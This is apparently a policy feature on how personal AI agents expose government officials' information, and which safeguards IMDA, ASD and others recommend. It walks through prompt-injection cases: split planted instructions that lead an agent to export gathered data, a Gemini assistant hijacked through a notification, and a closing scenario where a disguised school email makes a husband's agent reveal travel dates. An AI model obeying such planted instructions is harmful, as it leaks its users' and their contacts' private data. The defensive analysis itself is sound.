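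Approving an agent's steps one at a time can still miss an attack that an outsider spreads over several messages. In an example from IMDA, one planted instruction tells an agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. Another, which the agent stores separately, tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Following both results in data theft, though each instruction seems routine on its own.

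IMDA also tells users to avoid "a single 'all-powerful' OpenClaw agent" and to run several narrow ones. The adviser could use one agent for mail and another for her calendar, so that a stranger's email never reached the agent that had her flight details. But the agents would have to exchange information to plan a trip, and ASD warns in its guidance that if one agent fully trusts another, anyone who compromises the trusted agent can affect the one that trusts it.

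### Giving agents their own names and passwords

ASD and its partners want every agent to have its own identity, tied to a register of approved agents, instead of a borrowed login like the one the contractor reportedly supplied on the Pentagon network. They say systems should deny access "for any agent or cryptographic key" not on the register. Singapore is developing such a register for its officials, to track who owns each agent and what it does, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026).

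An agent with its own account can also work without ever holding a real password. IMDA recommends an arrangement that works like this:

1. The agent asks to open a file and supplies a placeholder where the password should go.
2. The request passes through a separate program, called a proxy, that the agent can't change. The proxy checks whether the rules allow it.
3. If they do, the proxy fetches a short-lived credential from a secure store, puts it in place of the placeholder and passes the request on.
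4. The agent receives the file, but never sees the credential.

An agent can't leak a password it has never had, so this would have prevented the worst part of what WIRED's sources described. It would not have stopped the agent from sending out the network map unless the proxy also blocked the website.

Registers and logs also have gaps. An unregistered agent that uses a person's login still looks like that person. In a hypothetical case in the ASD guidance, an attacker takes over a trusted purchasing agent and changes contracts. The logs look normal because they correctly record that the agent made the changes, but they don't show who was directing it.

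The logs also grow very long, and much of their content is repetitive. By default, OpenClaw stores its logs in a folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA tells users to move them. Complete logs may also hold copies of prompts and documents. A ministry that stores a year of them therefore creates another collection that a spy could steal, and needs to protect it as carefully as the original files.

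### Clearance and reporting duties

People with American security clearances already have to report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. A security service could add AI agents to the list. It might ask a question that officials could answer without knowing what a language model is, such as "Does any program read an account in which you discuss work or official travel?"

With reporting, a service would at least know how many of its people run private agents. It would also know whom to warn if researchers found a flaw in Muse. The November advisory advises users whose agent misbehaves to stop it, disconnect the accounts it can reach, and save its activity records before deleting anything suspicious. An employer could add a phone number to these instructions.

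Like contractors reporting security incidents, people will report honestly only if the consequences of admitting something early are milder than those of being caught. The security service can't check most answers, and the answers will soon be out of date because people can add an account to an agent in a few taps. A list of which officials use which agents would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, so it should be short and well guarded.

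### Agents that come with the phone

Google's Gemini assistant is part of many Android phones, and researchers have hijacked it through a notification. Banning built-in assistants from private phones would mean banning some people's phones altogether. A software update can also turn an assistant that answers questions on a previously acceptable phone into an agent that sends messages.

On a work phone, administrators can usually disable the assistant or limit what it reads, and they should check those settings after every major update. On a private phone, only the owner can do this. Staff can deny the assistant access to mail and messages, and set their messaging apps to hide message text in notifications. This gives the assistant less to read and outsiders fewer ways to reach it. But the owner has to find several settings, and an employer can't easily tell whether staff have changed them.

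### What an employer may inspect

Employers have much wider powers over equipment they own than over employees' personal devices. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed a police department to read an officer's text messages on a city-issued pager. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by contrast, declined to hand over his private phone when the Pentagon's inspector general wanted to examine it.

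European employers can face limits on monitoring even their own systems. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. One reason was that the courts hadn't established whether the company had told him beforehand how far its monitoring would go.

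A security service can ask more of its staff than an ordinary employer can, because they accept intrusive vetting when they join. But inspecting their phones would expose messages from other people who never agreed to it. Routine inspections would also create a central store of the private details that foreign recruiters look for.

Some phones can keep work apps in a separate area that the employer manages, so the employer can wipe work mail without seeing family photographs. For most staff this is fairer than a search of the phone, but it gives the employer no control over an agent in the private part of the phone.

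Rules for relatives are even harder to impose. An employer has no contract with an official's husband, and holding her responsible for his phone would mean punishing her for something she may not know about. The employer can explain the risk to families and offer to help with their settings. ASD (2026) tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but a man who lets an agent manage the school run has no reason to think that task is risky or sensitive.

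### Other people's agents

An agent can read an official's mail even if she has never used one, because the person she writes to may have connected an agent to their account. The Singaporean advisory warns that agents can build profiles of their users' contacts. It asks users to consider whether those contacts would be comfortable with this, and to disclose when an agent has prepared or sent a message, according to AsiaOne. This disclosure is courteous, but the contact sees it only in the reply, after the agent has read the original message.

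A ministry's block on outside programs protects both senders and recipients of internal messages if it covers every mailbox. This protection ends when a message goes to a private account, another ministry or a foreign delegation.

The mail system would have to enforce any restriction on agents processing officials' emails. Officials could add a line telling agents not to process an email, but an agent that resists instructions in strangers' emails would ignore it, and one that obeys it would be vulnerable to prompt injection.

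Removing information from an agent system is even harder. PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, warns organisations that the system's data flows may make it difficult to find everything the system holds about one person. A colleague who agrees to delete the adviser's email may still have a summary of it in his agent's memory.

The adviser can therefore protect herself dependably only by choosing what she sends outside official systems. This is somewhat less convenient for her, and her friends will get less news from her.

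### One adviser, two phones and a husband

If the ministry adopted all of these rules, the adviser would have a managed work phone with an approved agent that can't write to outsiders without her consent. She would keep her personal agent on her private phone, report it, and stop copying official trips into its calendar. But her husband's agent, Muse, would still read his mail and the family's shared calendar.

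| Information | Main protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Her negotiating brief | It stays in a work mailbox that outside agents can't open | A flaw in the approved agent, or misuse by its operator |
| What she says in the secure room | Both phones stay in the locker | Anything she writes about it privately later |
| Her flights and hotel | They stay in the work calendar | Confirmations that an airline or hotel sends to her private address |
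| The dates she is away | Her husband's discretion | The shared calendar, which his agent reads |
| Her views on colleagues | Her own discretion | Messages to friends whose agents read them |

A foreign intelligence service that wanted her travel dates could now send her husband an email disguised as a school notice. His agent would read it, follow a hidden instruction to check the family calendar, and reply with "Geneva, Tuesday to Friday". The ministry's logs would contain no record of this, because neither of her phones was involved. She would have broken no rule unless the ministry had told her to keep destinations out of the family calendar, and the ministry's rules don't apply to her husband.

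The service has learned when she will be in Geneva and when she won't be at home, but not the brief, the hotel or the names of her colleagues, all of which her own agent could have leaked before the rules took effect. She could reduce the leak further by telling her husband in person that she is going to Geneva and writing only "away" in the family calendar, which would still let him know when to collect the children.
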